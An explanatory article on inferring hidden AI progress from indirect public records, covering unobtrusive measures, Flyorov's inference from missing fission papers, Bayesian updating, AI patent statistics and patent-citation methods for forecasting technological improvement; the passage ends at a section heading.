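# Indirect evidence of AI capability: patents, platform behaviour, economic signals and state activity

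## How hidden technical progress can be inferred from public records

Indirect evidence of AI capability comes from records that people keep for reasons other than measuring AI. Patent offices publish applications because the law requires it, listed companies file accounts for their investors, and security firms write up intrusions to warn their customers. AI affects what these records contain, so an outside analyst can try to infer from them what AI systems can do.

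Analysts use public records to infer AI capability because most of the direct evidence comes from the developers. Capability here means what a system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not it has been released. A frontier developer, meaning an organisation that trains models at or near the best performance known at the time, learns what a new model can do before anyone else. It then decides whether and when to publish, and which test results to include. It can use the model in its own work for months before selling it, or never sell it. Announcements alone therefore do not show how far capability has advanced beyond what they describe.

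The records are of four kinds: patents; platform behaviour, which is what AI companies release and how they run their services; economic signals, such as spending, revenue, jobs and market prices; and state activity, which covers cyber operations and government decisions. Analysts use them to judge whether a breakthrough has happened and where, and a record that helps with one of these questions can be useless for the other.

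### Measuring without asking

Social scientists worked out the logic of this kind of evidence long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1966 Eugene Webb, Donald Campbell, Richard Schwartz and Lee Sechrest published *Unobtrusive Measures*. *Unobtrusive measures for media research* (Araujo and Neijens, 2021) treats the book as the first systematic account of the subject. The book defines an unobtrusive measure as one that needs no cooperation from a respondent and does not itself "contaminate the response". Almost the same definition applies to AI, where an unobtrusive indicator is a measure that an analyst takes from records or behaviour that exist for other reasons, without asking the party under study.

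Webb and his colleagues sorted such measures into types. Physical traces are either wear, called erosion, or deposits, called accretion. MacEwan University's *Unobtrusive Methods* repeats one of their best-known examples, the use of worn floor tiles to judge which museum exhibits are most popular. Archives are documents that institutions and people produce anyway, such as sales figures, voting records and letters. Simple observation means watching behaviour without intervening. Bouchard's *Unobtrusive Measures* (1976) reviewed the literature under four headings: physical traces, archives, simple observation and measurements that researchers gather with hardware.

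Most of the evidence on AI is archival. But recording an AI service's prices and response times every day is simple observation, and the log entries and malicious files that an intruder leaves on a victim's machines are literal accretion.

Public records involve no respondent whom the study could influence. People who know they are being studied may change their behaviour, which is called reactivity. The textbook case is the Hawthorne effect. Researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne factory varied the lighting, and output rose even when the light got worse. Later readers credited the attention the workers were getting, though University of North Texas' *Unobtrusive Methods* notes that a 2009 reanalysis found the original results may have been overstated. An AI company answering a questionnaire about its progress has customers, investors and regulators in mind, but it has much less reason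 to alter its electricity consumption to influence them. Araujo and Neijens add that unobtrusive measures can cover past periods and people who are hard to question, such as busy chief executives.

An analyst who relies on public records gives up control over what gets recorded. Webb and his colleagues called the two main dangers selective deposit, where some events never enter the archive, and selective survival, where some entries do not last. Definitions also change from year to year, and the variable the analyst wants may be missing because whoever designed the form had no use for it.

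A less obvious problem is that the same measure can be taken as evidence of different things. Araujo and Neijens cite work by Hill, White and Wallace on studies in which different researchers used much the same counts of words such as "my" and "me" to measure Machiavellianism, narcissism and self-confidence. The remedy they quote is for researchers to give a reason why a measure tracks the thing of interest and to rule out the other things it might track. For example, a jump in a developer's electricity use could result from better models or from more customers for the old ones.

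### Georgy Flyorov and the missing fission papers

The best-known historical inference of this kind concerns the atomic bomb. Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) was a 29-year-old Soviet nuclear physicist in the spring of 1942. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without being struck by a neutron. Their detector had kept registering fissions after they removed the neutron source. Their supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, insisted on a control experiment to rule out cosmic rays as the cause. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) describes how it took place at night in a Moscow metro station.

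After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Flyorov volunteered for the army and became a lieutenant in a reconnaissance squadron. He tried to keep up with uranium research in his spare time. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly before the war. He concluded that other countries had classified the work, and inferred from this that they were trying to build an atomic bomb.

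Flerov wrote to Kurchatov, to Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science on the State Defence Committee, and to Stalin. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, the letter to Kurchatov contained pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. He told Stalin that once the West had the weapon, there would be no time to decide who was to blame for dropping the work.

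He had noticed more than a fall in the number of papers. His own discovery was obviously important to a fast-moving field, yet the 1940 paper announcing it passed without comment, according to the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books. A drop in publications could have many causes, but it is harder to find an innocent explanation when the laboratories best placed to follow up a major result don't respond to it.

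Still, several other explanations would have produced a similar gap, and a careful reader had to deal with each of them.

One was general wartime censorship. A wartime item in TIME reported "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and said that *The Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had so little open research to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. Censorship on that scale thins out every subject, so missing fission papers need not mean a bomb. The test would be a comparison: did fission vanish outright while neighbouring topics merely shrank? (The same item said openly that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, half-built 4,900-ton cyclotron included. A reader with access to American news magazines had a plainer clue than Flyorov's.)

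Another explanation was that the physicists had left for other war work. Russian histories differ slightly on when open uranium papers disappeared. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Participation in the Soviet atomic project), put it in mid-1940, while Kovalchuk and colleagues put it at the end of that year. The United States was not yet at war on either date, so a wartime call-up explains a gap in British or German papers much better than one in American papers.

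There were also more ordinary explanations. Foreign journals might not have been reaching Flyorov, a Soviet air force lieutenant, though he could check this by seeing whether papers on other subjects still arrived. The field might also have reached a dead end and lost its audience, but Flyorov had reason to doubt that because he had calculated that a bomb could work. The encyclopedia entry gives his conclusion without describing how he ruled out other explanations, if he did, and he probably relied heavily on his confidence in the physics.

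A German physicist who applied Flyorov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 would have inferred a Soviet bomb project that did not yet exist. Dyakov and Gurevich write that Soviet nuclear research practically stopped after the invasion. Kurchatov spent the late summer and autumn of 1941 protecting ships of the Black Sea Fleet from magnetic mines, and his team had demagnetised more than fifty by 26 October. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, two of the country's leading fission theorists, sent a journal the second half of a review in 1941. It correctly estimated the critical mass (the amount of material that a chain reaction needs), but it was not published until 1983.

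Flyorov was right that secret work was under way, but he could not tell from the gap in the journals how far it had got. When he wrote to Stalin, no country had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction; Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago did so that December. The gap was evidence that capable people thought a bomb might be possible and were pursuing it, but not evidence that they could build one.

Flyorov also could not tell from the journals who was ahead, because German, British and American work had all disappeared from them. Germany had started from the best position, with the strongest tradition in nuclear physics and, after its conquests, Czech uranium mines and a Norwegian heavy-water plant. Yet its project began to stall in 1942 and had effectively dropped out of the race by 1943, as Kovalchuk and colleagues recount. The American project tested a bomb in July 1945. That year Flyorov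 went to Germany on a Soviet mission, where his group learned that the German project had not advanced very far.

Whether Flerov was right is a separate question from how much his letters influenced the Soviet decision to start a weapons programme. Kaftanov later recalled them as one of the essential factors, but he was not a typical recipient. He had visited the Berlin laboratory where Otto Hahn discovered fission and already knew what was at stake. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter Flerov sent him, and Dyakov and Gurevich say the fate of the original letters is still unknown.

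Meanwhile the Soviet state had a better source, because by October 1941 its intelligence service held the text of one of the two reports by Britain's MAUD Committee, which had studied the military use of atomic energy. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* also credits secret reports from soon after the German invasion with turning the Kremlin's attention to its own nuclear scientists. On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible.

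Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute Kurchatov founded, estimate that espionage shortened the Soviet project by about a year, partly by helping its scientists choose which lines of research to follow. The absence of published papers could not have given them that guidance. The popular version of the story leaves out most of this and contains errors. For example, the Linda Hall Library, which calls the inference "almost Holmesian", says Flyorov searched *Physical Review Letters*, a journal that first appeared in 1958, years after his search.

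### From discovery to economic effect

A new capability usually passes through several stages before it shows up in the wider economy, and it appears in different records at different stages.

| Stage | What happens | Records that attach here |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers find a method, or train a model, that does something new | Patent applications; a sudden halt in publication |
| Internal use | The developer, or a state, puts it to work without offering it to anyone else | Platform behaviour, such as a change in the pace of a company's output; cyber operations that victims detect; decisions by governments with early knowledge |
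| Release | Outsiders can use it | Platform behaviour: launches, prices, usage limits |
| Adoption | Customers build it into their own work | Economic signals: the developer's revenue, customers' spending |
| Economic effect | Output, employment and wages change | Economic signals: official statistics |

Two of the economic signals appear at different points in the sequence than the table might suggest. Spending on chips and data centres comes before discovery, because a developer has to buy the computers before it can train anything on them. This spending is evidence of the developer's intentions and budget. Market prices can move at any stage, because they reflect what traders expect of later stages and can change whenever somebody learns something. In the 1950s, for example, the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices that the hydrogen bomb used lithium.

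The sequence can also stop partway, as it did with the atomic bomb until August 1945. If a developer keeps a model for internal deployment (use in its own work, before or instead of public release), an analyst who watches only launches and customer numbers will see no sign of it, however capable it is. Its effects may still show up in the company's accounts or pace of work.

### Lag, coverage, false alarms and reactivity

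Lag is the time between a capability existing and an indicator showing it. It includes both the time an event takes to leave a trace and the time the trace takes to become public. Patents correspond to the earliest stage in the table but can still appear late, because outsiders can't read an application until some time after it is filed. Analysts call an indicator leading if it changes before the capability it is meant to show, and lagging if it changes after. The fission silence was a leading indicator that came some four and a half to five years before the first test. Such an early signal is less useful than it sounds, because it also appears for projects that fail.

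Coverage is the share of relevant developers or events that an indicator can register. Flyorov's method relied on noticing that scientists had stopped publishing, so it worked on laboratories with a public record but would have missed a group that had worked in secret from the start. Araujo and Neijens describe the same problem with using Twitter to measure public opinion, because its users are only part of the population and many of them never post.

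An indicator gives a false alarm when it fires although nothing has happened, as it would have for the Soviet journals of 1942. Two standard measures of an indicator's performance are precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall, the share of true items that are flagged. An analyst can usually raise one by lowering the other. Treating every thin journal issue as a sign of a secret weapon would have caught every real project, but it would also have flagged many physicists who had left to work on radar.

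People may change their behaviour when they know they are being studied, an effect called reactivity. Unobtrusive measures such as archival data are meant to avoid it, but McGraw Hill's *Research Methods in Psychology* cautions that it can still affect how records are made, especially when they are public. Patents, company announcements and job advertisements are all public. A company that knows analysts count its patents can file more of them, and a government that knows its rivals look for gaps in its journals can fill them with harmless papers. Flyorov's method depended on the censors not filling the gaps in this way.

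### How far one signal should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that a breakthrough has happened divided by the probability that it has not, before the analyst looks at the new signal. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if a breakthrough has happened than if it has not. The posterior odds are the odds the analyst should assign to a breakthrough after seeing the signal.

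Suppose the prior odds of a breakthrough are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. A signal then appears with a likelihood ratio of 3, for example because it occurs in 60% of cases with a breakthrough and 20% of cases without one. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. The signal has more than doubled the probability, but a breakthrough is still unlikely. If the prior odds had been 1 to 99, the same signal would have raised the probability from 1% to about 3%.

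Each innocent explanation for the signal raises the 20% figure and moves the ratio towards 1, where the signal carries no information. Flyorov's case was stronger because the American silence began in peacetime, when fewer innocent causes could account for it. The prior mattered just as much. A physicist who had sketched a workable bomb started with much higher odds of a secret project than an official who thought the idea fanciful, so the two could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same gap in the journals.

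The rule also puts a number on a signal that fails to appear, which is where coverage comes in. With the figures above, the signal is absent in 40% of cases with a breakthrough and 80% of cases without, a ratio of one half, so its absence lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%. Now take an indicator with poor coverage that appears in 6% of cases with a breakthrough and 2% without. Its likelihood ratio when it fires is still 3. When it does not fire, the probability falls only from 10% to 9.6%. Absence of evidence from an indicator like that is worth almost nothing, although its alarms deserve exactly the same weight as before. (The ratios of several signals multiply together only if the signals do not share a cause.)

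To judge which country was ahead, an analyst in 1942 would have compared how probable the silence was if Germany led with how probable it was if the United States did. Both governments had strong reasons to hide the work, so the two probabilities were about equal. Their ratio was therefore close to 1, and the silence barely changed the odds between the two countries. An analyst who started out thinking Germany was probably ahead, which was reasonable given its head start, would have continued to think so.

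## Counting AI patents: delays, classification and who files

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually until 20 years after filing. In return, the owner must describe the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. Few other public records contain technical detail in the inventor's own words, so patents seem a natural place to look for hidden progress in AI. How much an analyst can find depends mostly on when the descriptions become public and which companies file.

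### From discovery to publication

Patent offices in most countries publish an application 18 months after its earliest filing date, whether or not they have decided to grant a patent. The earliest filing is often a preliminary document. In the United States, an inventor can file a provisional application, which no examiner reads, and then has 12 months to file a full one. The inventor has the same 12 months to apply in other countries and keep the original date. All the documents that protect one invention, in any country, make up a patent family. Analysts usually count families because counting documents would count an invention five times if its owner applied in five countries.

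Suppose researchers at an American company find a better way to train language models on 1 March 2025.

| Date | Event | Months since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | The researchers find the method | 0 |
| 1 July 2025 | The company files a provisional application | 4 |
| 1 July 2026 | It files the full application | 16 |
| January 2027 | The patent office publishes the application | 22 |
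| Autumn 2028 | The office grants the patent | about 42 |

The law fixes the 18 months between the first filing and publication. The four months before filing are assumed, and a company that sees no rival close behind could take much longer. The grant date is based on a little over two years of examination, about the recent US average. An analyst who reads every application on the day it is published learns of the method 22 months after its discovery. One who counts only granted patents, as many academic studies do, waits about three and a half years.

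Some applications become public sooner. Chinese applicants can ask for early publication and often do. American applicants who pay for fast examination can get a patent, which is public, within about a year.

Other applications are published later or never. A US applicant can file a non-publication request if it certifies that it will not seek a patent on the invention in any country that publishes at 18 months. The application then stays confidential until the office grants the patent, so outsiders would first see the training method in autumn 2028. If the company abandoned the application before then, it would never be published. An applicant that makes this request gives up foreign protection, which is a lot to lose for an invention with a world market.

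The US government can also keep an application secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies review applications that might affect national security, and on their advice the patent office can issue a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor to disclose the invention and suspends the grant of a patent. Each order lasts a year at a time, and the agencies can keep renewing it. Around 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, most of them renewed from earlier years. China handles defence patents through a separate confidential system. These rules probably hide few commercial AI filings, but the patents most relevant to a military breakthrough are likely to be missing from the public record.

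### Language models in the patent counts

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, tracks filings on generative AI, which covers systems that produce text, images, sound or code. Its *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) came out on 14 July 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026). The update counts 18,862 patent families that first appeared in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. The figure for 2023 was about 14,000. More families appeared in 2024 and 2025 combined than in the previous ten years.

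With an 18-month delay, most of the families published in 2025 were first filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024. WIPO attributes the surge to the research and commercial interest that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. An analyst who saw the doubling in July 2026 would therefore have been looking at activity from about two years earlier, not evidence of a recent breakthrough.

WIPO also sorted the families by type of model, which gives a rough measure of the lag. Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, are an older technique in which one neural network makes synthetic images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, 2,370 new families concerned GANs and only 881 concerned large language models. Anyone judging the field's direction from that year's patents would have picked GANs. By 2025 language models led by about 14,100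 to 5,245.

The 2023 figures mostly reflect patent families filed between mid-2021 and mid-2022, before ChatGPT. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that showed researchers how much a large language model could do, had been public since mid-2020, so most of these applicants had at least a year to react to it, but few of them did. Language models took at least three and a half years after GPT-3 to overtake GANs in the patent counts, about twice the legal delay. Most applicants seem to have responded to a commercial success, some time after the capability first existed.

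Part of the jump may also reflect a change in vocabulary. WIPO assigned model types from the words in titles, abstracts and claims, and it suspects that applicants who once wrote "autoregressive model" now write "large language model". Only 126 families were classified under the older label in 2023, so counting them all as large language models would barely change the comparison. The change in vocabulary could matter more for applications that described a language model in 2021 without using either term.

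WIPO separately counts patent families with publications in at least two jurisdictions. Filing abroad costs money, so applicants who do it presumably expect the invention to earn something. Only 3,297 of the 2025 families, about 9%, qualify. Their number grew by 71% between 2023 and 2025, while the total grew by about 170%. The gap will narrow somewhat, because recent families have had less time to spread to other countries. WIPO also attributes the low share to Chinese applicants, who account for most of the total and file mainly at home.

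### Deciding which patents are about AI

Neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI, so analysts build their own definitions from the text of applications and the technical codes examiners give them. One such code, for computing based on biological models, covers neural networks. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) combines codes with a list of keywords. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) uses machine learning instead, and many researchers rely on the results.

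To train its classifier, the USPTO collected a "seed" set of patents classified as AI under each of four separate systems. It drew an "anti-seed" set of non-AI patents from documents not closely linked to the seed set by citations, patent families or classification codes. A neural network learned to separate the two sets and then scored millions of other documents between 0 and 1. The office counts a document as AI if it scores at least 0.5 in any of eight fields, which include machine learning, vision and speech.

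*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts this classifier's precision at 40.5% and its recall at 37.5%. If it flags 1,000 patents, about 405 concern AI and 595 do not. Those 405 are 37.5% of all true AI patents, so there must be 1,080 in total, of which the classifier has missed 675. The total count is still nearly right, because the 595 wrongly flagged patents offset most of the 675 missed ones. But in a list of who owns the flagged patents, or what they describe, more than half the entries would come from patents that do not concern AI.

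The office's reported accuracy of about 87% sounds much better because accuracy is the share of all documents that a classifier gets right. When more than 80% of documents have nothing to do with AI, a program that always answers "not AI" is more than 80% accurate.

Fang and colleagues trained a newer language model on the same labelled documents and report 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall. At those rates, it would find 986 of 1,080 true AI patents and wrongly flag about 30 others. The improvement is probably real. Patents flagged only by their model are closer in citations to those flagged by both classifiers than patents flagged only by the USPTO are. In most fields, they are also closer in vocabulary. *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents* also reports large weaknesses in the standard methods and a model that outperforms the USPTO's.

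However, much of the gap between 40.5% and 97.0% comes from the tests, which differ greatly in difficulty. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 40.5% is for the original version of the USPTO's classifier, tested on documents from outside its training data, where borderline cases are common. Fang and colleagues tested their model on seed and anti-seed documents that they had held back from training. The USPTO had picked the anti-seed documents for being far from AI, so they are easy to tell apart from the seed documents. The updated USPTO classifier also does well on held-back documents that come mostly from those two sets, with 83.1% precision and 93.5% recall for machine learning.

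Even people do badly on hard cases. USPTO examiners who specialise in AI reached 34.8% precision and 81.6% recall on a random sample from outside the training data, so they were less precise than the software but missed far fewer AI patents. Pairolero and colleagues also had reviewers label 229 cases where the old and new classifiers disagreed. The new classifier had 68.2% precision and 79.0% recall on these, against 50% and 21.1% for the old one. Three people then checked 300 further documents that only the new classifier had labelled as AI. They agreed with the label for 38.7% of the documents overall, but one reviewer accepted 59% and another only 20%. Many patents describe software that takes in data and controls something, and specialists disagree about when that becomes AI.

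In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025) show how much the count can depend on the definition by applying four definitions to US patents from 1990 to 2019. A keyword search found 54,000 AI patents, WIPO's method 159,000, a method based on citations to scientific papers 178,000, and the USPTO classifier 595,000. The four lists together contain 732,000 patents, of which only 1.37%, about 10,000, appear on all four. The small size of the keyword list limits the possible overlap, but even on that list, fewer than one patent in five appears on all three of the others.

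Whether AI patent growth appears to be speeding up or slowing down also depends on the list used. The keyword and WIPO lists show growth speeding up since the 2000s, while the citation and USPTO lists show a slowdown in the most recent years.

Commercial counts have the same problem. WIPO found more than 435,000 AI families published in 2025 and classed 8.7% of them, or about 38,000, as generative AI. IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026), from a company that sells patent data, counts 209,518 AI applications for the same year and classes 23% of them, or about 48,000, as generative AI. IFI CLAIMS therefore finds less than half as much AI as WIPO but more generative AI. (Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate*, which reported the IFI CLAIMS data, gives the generative share as 16% worldwide, but IFI CLAIMS' own page gives that figure for the United States.) A trend is reliable only if it comes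 from a single series with a constant definition.

### China's volume and the end of filing subsidies

Inventors in China produced over 43,000 generative AI patent families in 2024 and 2025, about three quarters of the world total. The United States came second, with its count rising from about 1,185 families in 2023 to more than 4,380 in 2025.

China's lead in AI patents mostly reflects its lead in patents of all kinds, so it is weak evidence of a particular strength in AI. Fang and colleagues count 183,302 AI patents granted in China in 2023 and 48,197 in the United States, a ratio of 3.8. The ratio for all patents was 3.9, and AI made up about a fifth of the total in both countries.

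Government policy accounts for some of China's patent volume. Shanghai began subsidising patent applications in 1999, and within about a decade nearly every province had a similar scheme. Some schemes paid more than the cost of filing. National plans also set numerical targets, including 12 invention patents for every 10,000 people by 2020, and local officials pressed companies and universities to help meet them. The subsidies and targets gave applicants a reason to file weak inventions or to split one invention across several applications.

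In January 2021 the China National Intellectual Property Administration, the country's patent office, told local governments to stop assigning filing quotas, to end subsidies for applications by the end of June, and to end subsidies for granted patents by 2025. Grants of utility models, a cheaper kind of patent that China issues without full examination, fell from 3.12 million in 2021 to 2.09 million in 2023, according to the office's figures. Grants of invention patents, which are fully examined, rose from 696,000 to 921,000 over the same period. The office was also cracking down on sham applications, so the subsidy cuts explain only part of the fall in utility models.

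Fang and colleagues count only invention patents, the kind that kept growing. Almost all the generative AI families of 2024 and 2025 must date from after June 2021, so the old application subsidies cannot explain their rise. Other incentives remained. Patents help companies qualify for official high-tech status, which lowers their corporate tax rate from 25% to 15%. The national target for 2025 moved to "high-value" patents, which include those in strategic emerging industries, a category that covers AI. The new target may have given applicants more reason to present an invention as AI.

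### SoftBank's 2,985 families

SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, ranks first among owners of generative AI patents in WIPO's ranking, with 2,985 patent families. The Chinese internet company Tencent has 2,702 and the insurer Ping An has 2,240. Few people would name SoftBank among the leading developers of AI models. It filed nearly all of its patent families in 2023, and they became public in 2025.

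The most likely origin is an invention drive by SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son. In June 2023 he told shareholders that he had come up with more than 600 inventions since October 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that he presented ideas to ChatGPT every day, hoping to win its approval. SoftBank Group's annual report, *ソフトバンクグループレポート 2023* (2023), gives the number as about 630 and indicates that most concern AI far more advanced than today's. TelecomTV's *In the quest for AI immortality, Son also rises* adds that he had set up and staffed five offices to file the patents.

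Son's inventions match SoftBank's filings in timing and subject, but not quite in number. At a rate of 630 inventions in eight months, Son would have produced about 950 in all of 2023, a third of what SoftBank filed. The lawyers may have divided each invention into several applications, or other employees may have contributed. None of these accounts connects Son's inventions to the patent families WIPO counted, so the explanation is an inference.

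WIPO interprets the filings as a sign of a new type of patent owner, one that combines AI infrastructure, models and applications. SoftBank has invested in all three. But a company's research rarely goes from almost nothing to nearly 3,000 inventions and back within about a year, and a change in how much it decides to file can easily produce that pattern. If Son's sessions with ChatGPT are behind the patents, SoftBank's top ranking is also due in large part to OpenAI's model.

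A single campaign of this kind changes national figures. Japan went from 398 families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025 and overtook South Korea. Without SoftBank, the 2025 figure would be around 860. SoftBank also accounts for about a sixth of the worldwide increase between 2024 and 2025. An analyst should check whether one company caused a jump in a country's patents before interpreting it.

### The developers that hardly file

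Many of the other large patent owners are users of AI. State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, has 1,144 generative AI patent families, slightly more than the 1,083 held by Alphabet, Google's parent company. In IFI CLAIMS' figures for 2025, which cover all kinds of AI, several frontier developers have small patent counts by comparison.

| Company | AI patent applications worldwide, 2025 | In the United States |
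|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 2,162 | 682 |
| Google | 1,672 | 671 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 27 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | none found | none found |
| xAI | none found | none found |

OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI together account for 43 applications out of 209,518, or about one in 4,900.

IFI CLAIMS describes these as applications that companies "filed" in 2025, but the count cannot be complete because most applications first filed that year were still confidential when its analysis appeared in the summer of 2026. The figures must cover either applications that became public in 2025 or the part of the year's filings already visible, such as full applications that followed a 2024 provisional. IFI CLAIMS does not explain which. The zeros are also subject to change, and they depend on searching under the right names, since a developer can file through a parent company or an affiliate.

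Counts of OpenAI's portfolio disagree partly for the same reasons. WIPO reports that the company held 35 filings worldwide as of late 2025, while IFI CLAIMS gives 35 for 2025 alone. Both could be nearly right, because IFI CLAIMS had found fewer than five filings about two years earlier. But the agreement is only weak evidence that the figure is correct, because WIPO took its patent data from IFI CLAIMS and a partner firm, and both may be reporting the same count with different descriptions. Other totals will depend on whether the analyst counts families, applications or granted patents, and on how recently they searched.

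These companies have several reasons to prefer secrecy. Competitors could learn how a training method works from its patent and use it inside their own data centres, where the patent owner would struggle to detect it. A patent also takes years to be granted, and the method may be out of date by then. A trade secret costs little and can last indefinitely, but it gives no protection against a rival who finds the same method independently, and employees who change jobs take a good deal of knowledge with them.

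WIPO finds the same division in OpenAI's patent filings. They cover product features that competitors can see anyway, such as text editing, code generation and interfaces that handle several kinds of data, but leave out the basic design of the company's models. OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only for defence. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, told the television host Jay Leno that "patents are for the weak".

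Google is the main exception among frontier developers: it patents heavily and still competes. A breakthrough at Google might well lead to a patent application, but an analyst would have to find it among more than 1,600 others a year, about 22 months late. A breakthrough at Anthropic or xAI would probably not change the patent counts.

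## Whether patent statistics predict technical progress

Patent counts are a poor guide to which companies build the best AI models. They might still show how fast a whole technology is improving, since many companies contribute to most technologies and a good number of them file patents. Testing this requires a measure of improvement that does not come from patents.

### Patent counts and measured improvement

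Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, ran this test on 28 technologies. For each one they chose a measure of performance that buyers care about, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, and collected its values over several decades. Performance grew roughly exponentially in every case:

q(t) = q₀ × exp(k(t − t₀))

Here q(t) is performance in year t, q₀ is performance in a starting year t₀, and k is the improvement rate. A k of 0.35 means performance doubles every two years, about the pace of Moore's law for computer chips.

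They then collected the US patents on each technology and looked for features that went with a high k. The number of patents correlated only weakly with k (r = 0.33), accounting for about 11% of its variation. With 28 technologies, a correlation of that size could well be chance (p = 0.085), though a modest real relationship is also possible.

In MIT News' *Patents forecast technological change*, Benson gives the example of 3-D printing, which had 300 to 500 patents but was improving as fast as semiconductors, which had about 150,000. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) reports measured improvement rates (k) of 0.376 for 3-D printing and 0.363 for processor chips. A field can have many patents for reasons that don't make the technology better, such as its age or its companies' use of patents as leverage in licensing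 disputes.

Citations were much better predictors. A patent cites earlier patents that it builds on or has to distinguish itself from, so an important invention tends to collect many citations. Benson and Magee's best predictor was the average number of citations a technology's patents received within three years of publication, which had a correlation of 0.76 with k. This measure combines importance with immediacy, meaning how quickly other inventors take up new work. Total citations over any period had a correlation of only 0.48. The number of scientific papers that a technology's patents cited was only weakly correlated with k (0.20).

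To check that the result did not depend on a few technologies, they randomly split the 28 into two halves ten times and recalculated the correlation in each half. The correlation varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.07. They think that a fast-moving field produces important inventions that others use quickly, and that this raises both the citations and the rate of improvement, rather than the citations causing the progress.

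### Counting paths through the citation network

Later work by Magee's group replaced citation counts with centrality, a measure of how much of the patent record a patent connects. *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) tested several patent measures on 30 technologies and found centrality the most reliable.

The calculation treats every US patent as a point in a network and every citation as an arrow from a later patent to an earlier one. It then counts the paths that run through each patent. Suppose patent M cites two earlier patents, and three later patents cite M. Six paths (three times two) then run through M from the later patents to the earlier ones. If another patent cites one of the three later patents, the number of paths rises to eight, although M has gained no citations. No path runs through a patent that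 cites nothing, even if three others cite it, because it does not connect later work to earlier work.

Raw path counts are higher for older patents, which have had longer to collect citations, and in fields where inventors cite freely. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the citation network a thousand times. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) describes the rule. If patent A cites B and patent C cites D, the program can make A cite D and C cite B instead, but only if A and C come from the same year, B and D come from the same year, and the swap does not change how much each field cites itself and others. The shuffle therefore changes which patents are linked but keeps the number and age of each patent's citations.

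The researchers measure how many standard deviations a patent's real path count is from its average across the shuffled networks. They rank the result against other patents from the same year, which gives a score between 0 and 1. A patent with a score of 0.9 is more central than 90% of that year's patents, after allowing for its age, field and number of citations.

In the version that Triulzi and colleagues preferred, a technology's score, X, is the average centrality of the patents that its own patents cite. Those older patents have already collected citations, so an analyst does not have to wait for new patents to be cited. X probably predicts progress because a technology close to the centre of the network benefits from progress in many others. Better chips, for example, improve scanners and telephone networks as well as computers.

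### Turning centrality into a yearly rate

A regression fitted to the 30 technologies converts the score into an improvement rate:

estimated k = exp(6.160X − 5.019) × exp(σ²/2)

The second factor, in which σ² is the variance of the regression's errors, corrects for the regression predicting the logarithm of k instead of k itself. It is about 1.2 in the published estimates. For processor chips, X is 0.648, so the first factor is 0.358 and the corrected estimate is 0.436, compared with a measured 0.363. Raising X by 0.1 multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.85.

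To choose a predictor, the researchers used Monte Carlo cross-validation. They fitted a regression with a single patent measure to a random half of the 30 technologies, then used it to predict the improvement rates of the other half. They repeated this with many random splits for each successive year, using only the patents available up to that year. This guards against choosing a measure that happens to suit a few technologies or one period. Centrality of cited patents performed best, explaining 64% of the variance in the logarithm of the improvement rate.

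The remaining 36% leaves room for large errors, as some of the estimates in Triulzi and Magee show.

| Technology | Measured k | k estimated from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 0.432 | 0.454 |
| Processor chips | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| Wind turbines | 0.092 | 0.066 |
| Optical telecommunications | 0.651 | 0.375 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 |
| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 |

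For 21 of the 30 technologies, the estimate is within a factor of two of the measured rate. The final regression used all 30, so errors on new technologies are probably larger. The method can usually separate fast technologies from slow ones, but it would have put genome sequencing barely ahead of batteries, even though the measured rate for sequencing was four times as high.

### Where computing came out among 1,757 fields

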